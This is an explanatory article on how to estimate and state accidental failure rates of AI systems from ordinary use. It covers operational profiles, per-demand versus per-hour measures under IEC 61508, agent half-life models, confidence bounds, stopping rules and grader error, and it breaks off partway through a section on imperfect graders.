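# Estimating accidental AI failure rates from ordinary use, and the assumptions the estimates need

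## Failure rates on ordinary inputs and what they are used to claim

AI systems fail by accident in ordinary use, as when a chatbot misquotes a price or a transcription tool drops the word "not". People who build or buy these systems want to know how often this will happen. The usual method is to run the system on a sample of ordinary inputs, count the failures and project the count forward. Software reliability engineers, who study how often programs fail in use, worked on this kind of projection for decades before language models existed.

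Suppose a phone company runs a support assistant built on a language model. Its reviewers read 10,000 conversations sampled from last month and find no failures. The company still cannot claim that none of the two million conversations it expects next year will fail. An assistant that fails once in 20,000 conversations would have about a 61% chance of showing no failures in a sample of 10,000, and it would then fail about 100 times over the year.

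### Demands, failures and faults

A demand is one complete occasion on which somebody asks the system to do its job, and where it begins and ends is a choice. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical support assistant that answers billing questions but cannot change accounts, and treats the whole conversation as the demand. The demand starts with a new billing dispute and ends when the customer gets an adequate answer, is handed over to a human, gives up, or reaches a limit on the number of turns.

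A failure occurs when the system does not deliver the required service, as judged by a stated criterion. In Zhao's example, serious failures might include materially wrong billing guidance, disclosure of private account data, and a false report that the dispute is settled. An awkward phrase would not count. The criterion must also cover refusals, because a customer whom the assistant turns away receives no wrong information but also no help.

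A grader then applies the criterion. The grader can be a person, a program or another model, and software engineers call it the oracle. Graders make mistakes. Zhao cites an experiment by Zhou and colleagues on older language models in which participants overlooked some of the wrong answers, particularly on difficult questions. The criterion can also be wrong. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues point out in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* that a service can comply with its written specification and still be unacceptable to its users, in which case people may recognise the failure only from its consequences.

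A fault is a defect in the system that causes a failure when certain inputs or conditions occur, and it is dormant until then. In the support assistant, it might be a wrong association in the model's weights, an ambiguous line in its instructions or an out-of-date policy document. Faults are harder to count than failures. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) argue that a program has no unique set of faults, because two debugging teams would make different repairs and so report different faults. They prefer the term "failure region", meaning a set of failing inputs that some change to the program would fix. Their objection is stronger for a neural network, where a fault often can't be traced to a line of code. A failure rate avoids this problem because it requires agreement only about which occasions were failures.

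The last basic term is the operational profile, the probability distribution of the demands and conditions that the system meets in real use. Zhao's sample claim combines these terms. For customers who match a given profile, the company accepts a given version of the assistant only if an upper confidence bound (a cautious ceiling computed from the test results) on the probability of a serious failure in one billing conversation is below an illustrative 2.5%.

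### Why a fixed program has a failure probability

A program can have a probability of failing even though each failure has a fixed cause. A conventional program that fails on an input will fail on it every time it is in the same exact state, until somebody repairs it. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, explain that users still can't predict when failures will happen, because nobody knows which inputs will arrive next or which untried inputs would trigger a failure. Anyone who knew which inputs would trigger a failure could use that information to fix the program.

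Language models add another source of chance, because most services draw each piece of the output at random from a distribution the model computes. The same question can therefore get a right answer one time and a wrong answer the next. Small differences in wording also matter. Zhao cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning shifted the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older open model, by up to 76 percentage points.

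The probability of failure on demand, or pfd, puts these pieces together. It is the chance that the system fails on a demand drawn at random from the operational profile:

pfd = Σ p(x) · q(x)

Here p(x) is the frequency of input x in real use, q(x) is the probability that the system fails when it receives x, and the sum runs over all inputs. Frankl and colleagues give the version for a deterministic program, where q(x) is either 0 or 1, but for a language model q(x) can be any value from 0 to 1.

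Take a poor assistant that receives only three kinds of conversation.

| The customer's question | Share of use, p | Chance of failure, q | p × q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is my refund? | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Why did my bill go up? | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
| Why was I charged in two currencies? | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.0050 |
| All conversations | 1.00 | | 0.0059 |

The pfd is 0.0059, or 59 failures in 10,000 conversations on average, and the rarest question accounts for about 85% of them. If the same assistant is used by a company whose customers travel a great deal, so that the shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the pfd becomes 0.103, which is more than one failure in ten conversations. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) makes the general point that people speak loosely of a conventional software product's reliability when they mean its reliability in a particular environment,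 and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another.

### Random and systematic failures

Safety engineers divide failures into two kinds, and the division has caused confusion about software. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, defines a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time and results from hardware degradation, such as a relay corroding or a capacitor drying out. The boundary is not always clear. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post to an engineers' mailing list, objected that a stray particle flipping a bit in memory is a random event but hardly degradation.

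*Systematic failure* (2014), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary Electropedia, defines the term as a failure with a deterministic link to a cause that can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documentation. IEC 61508 puts every software failure in this class. The chapter *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* rejects the conclusion, drawn by some engineers, that statistics therefore have no place in judging software. In Littlewood's phrasing, "systematic" describes the fault mechanism and not the failure process. If a program always fails on input I, and I turns up at random, then the failures turn up at random too.

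An accidental failure of the support assistant is systematic in this sense. The model's weights do not wear out, and neither waiting nor switching to an identical server makes the assistant less likely to misread the two-currency question. Chance determines only when the question arrives and, because the model samples its output, whether a given attempt goes wrong. That is enough to justify a probability, but not everything that engineers do with worn relays. A spare relay offers protection because two relays of the same design wear out at different times, whereas a second copy of a model has the same faults as the first.

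### What "non-adversarial" means

A failure rate of this kind covers only non-adversarial use, in which nobody selects inputs because they make the system fail. Customers may still send strange inputs, such as half a bank statement, a sentence that changes language partway through or insults aimed at the assistant, and the operational profile should include these at whatever frequency they occur. The calculation is no longer valid when somebody sends an input because it causes a failure.

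A system that accepts a million equally common inputs and fails on exactly one of them has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of one in a million. A million ordinary demands will produce one failure on average, but a person who has found the bad input can send it 1,000 times and get 1,000 failures. The risk from such a person depends on how hard the input is to find, and the pfd is the same whether that takes a year of work or a quick look at a web forum.

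Sampling does not remove the problem. A pfd of one in a million could also come from an input that makes up one demand in 10,000 and fails one time in 100. Someone who repeats that input 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one failure, and one is enough if it discloses another customer's data.

Avižienis and colleagues call an internal fault of this sort a vulnerability when it allows something outside the system to do harm. The fault may be an honest programming mistake, but the event is malicious because someone exploits it on purpose. They also describe malicious faults that someone plants during development, such as a logic bomb, which is hidden code that stays inactive until a set time or condition triggers it. Testing on ordinary inputs gives no assurance against these faults either, because whoever plants one can choose a trigger that ordinary inputs never contain.

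### Finding faults and estimating reliability

Testers often choose inputs that they expect to cause failures, so that the causes can be found and removed. Frankl and colleagues call this debug testing. In operational testing, the tester instead draws inputs at the frequencies they have in real use and observes which ones cause failures. Zhao compares debug testing to driving lessons, in which the instructor repeats the manoeuvres that the learner finds hard, and operational testing to the driving examination.

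The number of faults in a program can be a poor guide to how often it fails, as data from IBM show. In a 1984 study, Ed Adams examined the failure reports for nine of the company's large software products and sorted the faults by how long each would take, on average, to cause a failure. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, averaged his figures over the nine products and calculated the share of user-visible failures that each class of fault would cause.

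| Mean time for a fault to show itself (years of use) | Share of faults | Share of failures users see |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

A third of the faults would each cause a failure at a single installation about once in 5,000 years. IBM learned of them because it had many customers. Across 10,000 installations, a 5,000-year fault causes a failure about twice a year. The two most active classes contain 1.4% of the faults and cause 53.7% of the failures. Zhao calculates that removing 100 of the 5,000-year faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one five-year fault lowers it by 0.2. A program with many faults can therefore be more reliable than a program with few. Adams's data set is old, and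 Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, calls it tiny. He adds that it is one of the few public data sets to record how much people used the software, which IBM knew because it charged by machine usage.

Cobb and Mills calculated that testing by expected use improves a program's mean time to failure 21 times as effectively as testing that tries to cover every path through the code. They were promoting a development method built on usage testing, and they assumed that path-coverage testing finds rare failures as readily as common ones. Frankl and colleagues make a more even comparison. In their simplest model, a program has one failure region, which an ordinary input hits with probability q and a tester's hand-picked input hits with probability d. If testers repair the fault perfectly after the first hit, the expected probability of failure on demand after T tests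 is q(1 − q)^T for operational testing and q(1 − d)^T for debug testing, so debug testing gives the lower expected value whenever d is larger than q.

With q at one in 10,000, d at one in 100 and 500 tests, the hand-picked inputs miss the failure region less than 1% of the time and the ordinary inputs miss it 95% of the time. A developer who wants to improve this program should pick the inputs by hand. But a tester who made no repairs and only counted failures would expect five among the 500 hand-picked inputs, and would put the failure rate at one in 100, a hundred times too high. The estimate can just as easily be too low, if the tester's hunches point to inputs that happen to work. Frankl and colleagues conclude that the chance of hitting a failure region with inputs chosen in any way other than sampling from the operational profile "bears no necessary relation" to the failure probability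 in use. Hard benchmarks for language models have the same limitation. Zhao classes benchmarks that collect difficult tasks to expose weaknesses as closer to debug testing, and a score on one is evidence about reliability only if there is a justified way to relate it to the frequencies of real use.

### The assumptions behind the projection

The phone company sampled its conversations from real traffic, which is the right kind of test for its claim. It still needs four assumptions to draw a conclusion about next year from no failures in 10,000 conversations. The grading must be accurate, since a reviewer who passes a wrong answer because it sounds right records a failure as a success. The sample must be representative, with each kind of conversation as common as it will be next year, unless the company can reweight the results to match. The assistant, its use and the grading must stay the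 same from the test to the end of the year, an assumption called stationarity. The failures must also be independent, meaning that, given the failure probability, one failure does not change the probability of another. If the same few hundred customers account for all 10,000 conversations, the test can carry much less information than 10,000 independent trials.

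## Stating failures per query, per hour and per deployment

The phone company can describe one support assistant as failing once in 20,000 conversations or as failing 100 times a year. Both statements are correct, but people may be more willing to approve the assistant if they hear only the first. Engineers who build safety equipment face the same problem, and their main standard, IEC 61508, has two measures of failure.

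### The two measures in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 applies to safety functions, which bring equipment to a safe state or keep it there, such as shutting a pipeline valve when the pressure gets too high. The standard sets targets for dangerous failures, meaning those that stop the function from providing protection. For a function that is needed no more than once a year, the measure is the average probability of a dangerous failure on demand (PFDavg). For a function that is needed more often ("high-demand" mode) or acts all the time ("continuous" mode), it is the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH).

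The standard sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest.

| Level | Low demand: dangerous failures per demand (PFDavg) | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour (PFH) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
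| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |

*Concepts and Requirements*, a set of teaching slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, puts SIL 2 into everyday terms. A low-demand function must fail less than once in 100 demands, and a high-demand one less than once in 100 years, if a year is rounded to 10,000 hours. According to *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, the standard accepts no claim better than the lower ends of the SIL 4 ranges, which are one failure in 100,000 demands and one in a billion hours.

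PFDavg is an average over time because idle hardware can break without anyone noticing. Suppose a shut-off valve seizes at a rate of one in a million per hour, and engineers test it once a year. The chance that it has seized is zero just after a test and rises to about 0.0088 just before the next one. The average is 0.0044, which is in the SIL 2 range. Testing twice a year would halve the average without any improvement to the valve.

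Aviation uses the hourly form. Regulators of large airliners require any catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as about one in a billion per flight hour. They got that number by accepting one catastrophic accident from system failures per ten million flight hours and dividing that rate among an assumed 100 failure conditions. If a fleet flew 50 million hours a year, a single condition at the target rate would cause an accident about once every 20 years.

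### Converting one unit into another

Let p be the probability of failure on demand, N the number of demands, λ the failure rate per hour and t the time in hours. Three formulas do most of the work:

expected failures = N × p

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^N

chance of no failure during time t = exp(−λt)

The first formula holds even when failures are linked, but the second and third need independent failures and a constant p or λ. Multiplying p by the number of demands per hour gives λ. This requires separate information about how often demands arrive, because a pfd contains no reference to time.

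Here is a system with a pfd of one in a million, at several scales of use.

| Exposure | Queries | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| One person for a year, at 20 queries a day | 7,300 | 0.0073 | 0.7% |
| A firm with 10,000 such people, for one day | 200,000 | 0.2 | 18% |
| A million queries | 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| A service with 100 million queries a day, for one hour | 4.2 million | 4.2 | 98% |
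| The same service for one day | 100 million | 100 | almost 100% |

A one-in-a-million failure has about a 63% chance of happening at least once in a million tries, though people often expect it to be certain. A million tries produce one failure on average, but some batches of that size contain two or more, and about 37% contain none.

The service's owner could truthfully advertise that 99.9999% of its answers are acceptable, and a newspaper could truthfully report that the service fails 36,500 times a year. Using the wrong column of the tables in IEC 61508 can likewise make a high failure rate look low. Suppose the phone company's assistant failed once in 100,000 conversations, the best figure per demand that the standard lets anyone claim. With two million conversations a year, it would fail 20 times, or 0.0023 times an hour, which is more than 200 times the limit for SIL 1 in the hourly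 column. A device that gets one demand a year would, at the same rate per demand, fail once in 100,000 years. The assistant is not a safety function and would get no SIL, but the arithmetic shows why the standard switches to the hourly column when demands come more than once a year.

A person deciding whether to rely on an answer needs the probability of failure for that kind of task, or perhaps for a year of their own use. By the table's figures, this person would wait 137 years on average for a failure and might reasonably ignore the risk if the failure were mild. The operator needs the number of failures per day at each level of severity, because its staff must find and correct them and pay refunds.

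A regulator is responsible for everyone affected, so a better measure for it is the total number of failures over a whole deployment, across all the companies that use the same model. This total can rise while the product improves. If the probability of failure on demand (pfd) falls by a third and use doubles, the number of failures rises by a third. If a single failure would be a disaster, the regulator should also ask for the probability of at least one over the whole period of use.

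The choice of demand can also change the reported failure rate. Zhao notes that a claim about a language model might count failures per response, per token (a word or piece of a word), per conversation or per hour, and that these measures are not interchangeable. Suppose an assistant answers each customer in one message and misleads one customer in 1,000. If its owner then makes it ask three clarifying questions first, and it still misleads one customer in 1,000, the failure rate per message drops from one in 1,000 to one in 4,000.

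### Long tasks and the half-life of an agent

An AI agent is a model that works through a task by taking many actions, such as editing files and running programs. Its tasks can last for hours, so neither a query nor a task of unspecified length is a good unit for its failure rate. Statisticians who study lifetimes use the hazard, the rate of failure at a given moment among cases that have not yet failed.

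The evaluation organisation METR gathered the data behind most of this work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compares agents by their 50% time horizon, the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time. The length is the time that a human needs for the task, however long the agent takes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard for each minute of that human time. Its chance of success is then

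exp(−λt) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon, which Ord calls the agent's half-life by analogy with radioactive decay. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. The model also predicts how much shorter the tasks must be for higher reliability. An 80% success rate requires tasks about a third as long as the half-life, and a 99% success rate requires tasks about one seventieth as long, or 52 seconds for this agent.

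Ord suggested that this pattern arises because a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. One objection is that most steps hardly matter and failures come from a few decisive ones. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) makes this case for generated text. If each token had a 1% chance of being wrong, only 37% of 100-token passages would be free of errors. The paper cites studies in which roughly 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and argues that the rest carry almost no risk. If nine of the 100 tokens carried the 1% risk and the others carried none, 91% of passages would be free of errors.

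That argument by itself is consistent with a half-life. If nine tokens in every 100 are decisive however long the text, success still falls exponentially, only more slowly. The curve changes shape if the number of decisive tokens grows more slowly than the length. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesise that it does, but they have not fitted their model to data, and the model covers tokens, not agents' actions.

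Records of agents at work give more direct evidence on whether errors at different steps are independent. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, and human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Errors therefore cluster, so it is wrong to model the steps as independent.

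An agent can make a cluster of errors and still complete its task. After a first mistake, software agents still solved the task 72% of the time, because failed tests and error messages exposed the problem, while computer-use agents solved it only 19% of the time. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) found 381 errors in 50 failed runs, or 7.6 per run. They labelled one error in each run as critical, and the agents later repaired 62% of the others. Because this method assumes that each failed run has a single decisive error, it can't show that most do. Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of the runs that failed. The clustering objection is therefore right about many failures, but a large share build up gradually.

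The success curves also depart from a constant hazard. METR found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas Ord's model predicts a factor of about three. Ord withdrew the constant-hazard assumption in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after a reanalysis of METR's data persuaded him. The reanalysis used the Weibull curve, exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale and k sets the shape. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model and mostly near 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people.

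This makes a large difference at high reliability. With k at 0.6, the agent with a one-hour half-life reaches 99% success only on tasks of about three seconds, compared with 52 seconds under a constant hazard. METR's log-logistic curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull but gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer. Ord concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

Ord raised a further problem in a 2025 footnote. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant hazard of 2 per hour and the other half 0.2. Among very short tasks, the average hazard is 1.1 per hour. By two hours, the agent has failed 98% of the hard tasks, so nearly all its successes are on easy ones, and the average hazard among them is about 0.25. The average hazard therefore falls steeply with task length, even though the hazard within each task is constant.

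In *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (November 2026), Ruiqi Zhao (not the Zhao of the billing example) proved that this problem is general. No log-logistic or Weibull success curve, however precisely measured, can rule out a hazard that rises within each task. Repeated runs of the same task can help. Under a constant hazard, two successes at a one-hour task are as likely as one success at a two-hour task of the same kind, since both involve two hours of exposure. If the hazard falls during a task, success in the single long run is more likely, and if it rises, success in both short runs is more likely.

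Ruiqi Zhao applied this comparison to METR's records of individual runs and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. The analysis that paired runs launched at different times pointed to a rising hazard (k above 1) for all five of the most capable models in METR's older data release, and for three of the five models with enough data in the newer release. But when the analysis of the newer release used only tasks that METR had timed people doing, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise.

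The comparison assumes that runs are independent given the task, that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a one-hour task resembles the first hour of a longer one. METR's data cannot confirm these assumptions. A k above 1 might also just mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than human working time. Settling this would require running agents repeatedly on the same task cut to several lengths.

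For now, a half-life is a fair summary of how success changes around the 50% mark, but a poor basis for promising 99% success. A company that needs 99% success on ten-minute tasks should test ten-minute tasks and report the failure rate it measures.

### Whether software failures should have numbers at all

Safety engineers disagree about whether anybody should give software a failure probability, and IEC 61508 partly supports both sides. Lundteigen and Rausand connect the figures in the SIL tables to random hardware failures. Under the standard, software developers choose methods of specification, programming and testing from checklists. Statistical testing, listed as "probabilistic testing", is one technique among many.

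The aviation industry's guidance for airborne software, DO-178C, gives no advice on models that predict software reliability from development data, such as the rate at which testers find defects, because the methods available when its committee wrote it did not give trustworthy results. Instead, it lists development and verification objectives, with more objectives for software whose failure could do more harm. An airliner's hardware can therefore have a calculated failure rate, while its software has only an assurance level.

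Some critics go further and call software failure probabilities a misuse of statistics. One version of this criticism, that systematic failures leave no room for chance, is wrong because the inputs arrive by chance. Bev Littlewood, the safety specialist Peter Ladkin and others have made similar replies. The IEC 61508 chapter adds that engineers are also uncertain whether a specification captures what the system will need to do, and that statistical methods exist to describe behaviour under such uncertainty.

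The charge has more force against the coin-toss model behind most calculations. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* lists the conditions a program's runs must meet to be treated as tosses of one coin. Each run must begin from a proper starting state, the runs must be independent, and the failure probability must stay constant. Testers must also ensure that a hardware breakdown does not hide a software failure in the same run. An assistant that remembers a customer's earlier conversations breaks the first condition unless its testers reset the memory or include the whole history in the demand. These conditions do not rule the model out, but they are reasons to check it in each case.

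Supporters of statistical testing also warn against confusing a program's pfd with the standard's PFDavg. PFDavg measures how much of the time a function is unavailable, as with the seized valve, but a program that starts normally and returns a wrong answer was available throughout. The IEC 61508 chapter concludes that the two quantities are different and not strictly comparable. An engineer who measures a pfd of 0.0005 and reads "SIL 3" from the table has treated them as the same. The hourly column avoids this problem for software that fails at a constant rate, because PFH then equals that rate.

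The two camps disagree less than their language suggests. DO-178C objects to predicting reliability from a program's development history, which is different from running the finished program on realistic inputs and counting failures. Aviation also needs failure rates near one per billion hours, which are too low for ordinary testing to verify. A claim that a billing assistant fails in fewer than 2.5% of conversations is many orders of magnitude less demanding, and testers can check it with a moderate-sized sample.

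### Standards for AI in safety functions

Standards bodies have only begun to say how AI fits into this system. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), better known as TR 5469, is a technical report, so it describes risks and methods without setting requirements. It states that established functional-safety standards do not cover AI and that some of them forbid it. It lists several difficulties, including the lack of a prior specification, the limited coverage of any test and the drift of systems over time.

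TR 5469 classifies uses of AI by their relation to a system's safety function. Usage level A covers AI inside a safety-related system, with A1 for AI that can make the safety function's decisions automatically and A2 for uses such as diagnostics. Level B covers AI that engineers use only while developing the system. Level C covers AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, and level D covers AI that is separated enough to have no effect on it. A second scale classifies the technology itself, with Class I for AI that engineers can develop and review under existing standards.

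Level C bears directly on the choice of units, since one of the report's examples is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. If an AI controller lets the pressure in a plant climb too high once every two years, and a conventional shut-off fails once in 1,000 demands, an accident happens about once in 2,000 years. If an update to the AI raises the number of pressure excursions to 50 a year, and the shut-off performs as before, accidents happen about once in 20 years. Demands on the shut-off also now exceed the once-a-year threshold, so its owner has to meet a target per hour.

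A set of technical specifications, TS 22440, is in preparation and will go further. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside existing functional-safety standards. Part 2 will give guidance, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, the proposal for that part. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, gives examples of application. It has reached the committee-draft stage, and its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, but the draft can still change.

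### The parts of a complete claim

Most AI services fall outside these standards, so their owners have to decide what a reliability claim should contain. Xingyu Zhao offers a template in the billing example of November 2026.

| Part of the claim | Billing example | What a reader can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Customers who match a stated operational profile | Whether the figure applies to other customers |
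| Version | One fixed configuration, including the model, its instructions, its document search and its filters | Whether today's service is the one that the company tested |
| Unit | One billing-dispute conversation | How to convert the figure into failures per year |
| Severity | Level 3 or higher, such as wrong billing advice or disclosure of private data | Whether an awkward phrase counts the same as a data leak |
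| Bound | Below 2.5% | What result would lead the company to reject the service |
| Confidence | One-sided 95% | How much allowance the figure makes for luck in sampling |
| Validity period | A stated window, with limits on change | When the company has to test again |

Zhao also gives the grading rules and the grader their own version numbers, because a stricter grader can raise the measured failure rate of an assistant that has not changed.

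The bound and the confidence level matter when a result is close to the limit. In Zhao's illustration, a test gives an estimated failure probability of 1.8%, under the 2.5% limit, but the upper confidence bound is 2.9%, so the company should not accept the assistant on this evidence. The true probability may still be below 2.5%, and a larger test might show that it is.

The company chooses the limit in the template, and should convert it into failures per year before agreeing to it. If all two million of the phone company's yearly conversations were billing disputes, an assistant that failed in 2.5% of them would produce 50,000 serious failures a year.

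## From judged test results to an upper bound on the failure rate

Suppose for now that the phone company's 10,000 clean conversations meet all four assumptions: accurate grading, representativeness, stationarity and independence. The company can then calculate an upper bound on the failure probability, because a high probability would make 10,000 conversations without a failure very unlikely.

### The rule of three

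An assistant that fails with probability p in each conversation gets through n conversations without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were one in 1,000, the chance of 10,000 clean conversations would be about one in 22,000. If p were one in 10,000, it would be 37%. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which this chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

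p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 10,000 clean conversations, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the assistant fails in fewer than 3 conversations in 10,000. Over two million conversations a year, that still allows up to 600 failures. For 99% confidence, the 0.05 becomes 0.01 and the bound rises to 4.6/n.

The rule also gives the number of clean conversations needed to support a given limit. The 2.5% limit in the billing example needs only 119, a limit of one in 1,000 needs about 3,000, and a limit of one in a million needs about 3 million.

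An assistant that only just meets its limit will nearly always fail such a test. If its pfd is exactly one in a million, it has a 5% chance of getting through 3 million conversations without a failure. If its pfd is one in ten million, the chance is 74%. To have a 90% chance of passing, an assistant must have a pfd about 28 times lower than the limit its owner wants to claim.

### Tests in which something fails

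A test with failures can still support a bound. The tester looks for the value of p at which a test would produce that many failures or fewer only 5% of the time. For one failure, the equation is

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05

The left side adds the chance of no failures to the chance of exactly one. The solution is about 4.7/n, and the same method gives 6.3/n for two failures.

| Failures seen in 10,000 conversations | 95% upper bound, per 10,000 | 99% upper bound, per 10,000 |
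|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 13.1 |
| 10 | 17.0 | 20.1 |

The 95% bound is almost five times the observed rate with one failure, but only 1.7 times with ten. This method gives the upper end of the exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, which was published in 1934. Many textbooks use a shortcut that adds a multiple of the standard error to the observed rate, but it is unreliable when failures are few and gives an upper bound of zero when there are none.

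The upper bound also depends on whether the interval is one-sided or two-sided. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so after n trials with no failures its upper end is about 3.7/n, compared with about 3/n for a one-sided interval.

For systems that run continuously, hours or miles replace conversations, and the Poisson distribution replaces the binomial. If the failure rate is λ, the chance of no failure in t hours or miles is exp(−λt). Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound of λ ≈ 3/t. A delivery robot that covers 30,000 miles without a failure therefore has a 95% upper bound of one failure per 10,000 miles. For one or two failures, the 3 is again replaced by 4.7 or 6.3.

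### What 95% confidence means

The 95% describes the procedure for calculating the bound. If many testers each drew a fresh sample from the same assistant and calculated a bound, at least 95% of their bounds would be at or above the true pfd. This does not imply that a particular assistant's pfd has a 95% chance of being below its calculated bound.

Suppose 1,000 vendors each submit an assistant that fails in 4 of every 10,000 conversations, and a laboratory tests each one on 10,000 conversations. About 18 of the assistants will have no failures in testing, and the laboratory will incorrectly certify that they fail in fewer than 3 in 10,000. The bounds for the other 982 will be correct, so the procedure's error rate is 1.8%, which is within the 5% it allows. But a buyer who sees only the 18 certificates can't tell that they are all wrong.

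To say how probable different values of one assistant's pfd are, the buyer also needs prior beliefs about the pfd. These beliefs can be incomplete, as in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025).

### Stopping early and starting again

These bounds assume that the tester chose the size of the test before seeing any results. Suppose a tester plans to read 3,000 conversations to show that an assistant fails in fewer than one in 1,000. One of the 3,000 is a failure, so the tester reads on to 4,700, where one failure is acceptable. If a second failure turns up, the tester continues to 6,300. This breaks the assumption, because the tester keeps extending the test until the results look good enough.

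Each of these tests would be fair on its own, but using all three gives a bad assistant three chances to pass. An assistant with a pfd of exactly one in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing at the first check, 7.6% by the second and 9.4% by the third. The tester can avoid this by planning the checks in advance and dividing the 5% among them. With two checks at 2.5% each, the assistant passes if it has no failures in about 3,700 conversations or at most one failure in about 5,600.

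Restarting the count after each failure is a bigger problem. If the engineers' repairs don't lower the failure rate, an assistant whose rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt, and more than a 50% chance of passing within 14 attempts.

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) examines a real dispute about restarting a test after a failure. A utility company wanted statistical evidence that its software for shutting down a nuclear reactor fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. It planned to run 5,000 simulated demands and accept no failures, although 4,603 demands without a failure are enough for 99% confidence. If the software failed, the regulator would insist on a repair, and one proposal was to repeat the same test on the repaired program. This seems cautious, because the program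 gets no credit for the demands it handled correctly before it failed.

The proposal can still be too lenient, because it also ignores the failure. A program with one failure needs 6,636 demands in total to support the same bound, wherever the failure comes. If it fails on demand 1,000, it must then handle another 5,636 without failing, which is more than the original test required, whereas after a failure on demand 4,603 it needs only 2,033 more.

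Littlewood and Wright also object to using the bound as a target. A 99% bound leaves a 1% chance that the pfd is higher, with no limit on how much higher, so they think it rash to treat the bound as the true pfd. They would rather set a minimum probability that the software gets through a stated number of future demands without failing. If every pfd is equally likely beforehand, 4,602 clean demands give an 82% chance that the next 1,000 will be clean. After one failure, reaching 82% takes 9,681 demands in total, so even a program that fails on the last demand of the original test then faces a second test longer than the first.

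Littlewood and Wright's model assumes that a repair leaves the probability of failure on demand unchanged. This is cautious if the repair works, but not if it introduces a worse fault. They concede that their rules are not conservative enough for this reason. The problem is more serious for a language model, because new instructions or retraining can change its answers to questions unrelated to the failure.

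The order of the tests also matters. The utility found it convenient to run the reactor demands in batches, one type of accident at a time. A tester who does this has to finish the whole test before drawing a conclusion, because the first failure in a sorted list may not be the first in a random one. The same applies to reviewers who read all the refund conversations before the others.

### When the grader makes mistakes

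All of these calculations assume that the grader's verdicts are correct. Software engineers have long known that verdicts can be wrong. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997), a manual for suppliers to the European Space Agency, includes procedures for imperfect graders.

Two numbers describe a grader's errors. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of real failures that it flags. Its false-positive rate, f, is the share of acceptable conversations that it flags by mistake. If a fraction p of the conversations are failures, the grader flags s × p of all conversations correctly and f × (1 − p) wrongly, so

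observed rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for the true rate gives

p = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

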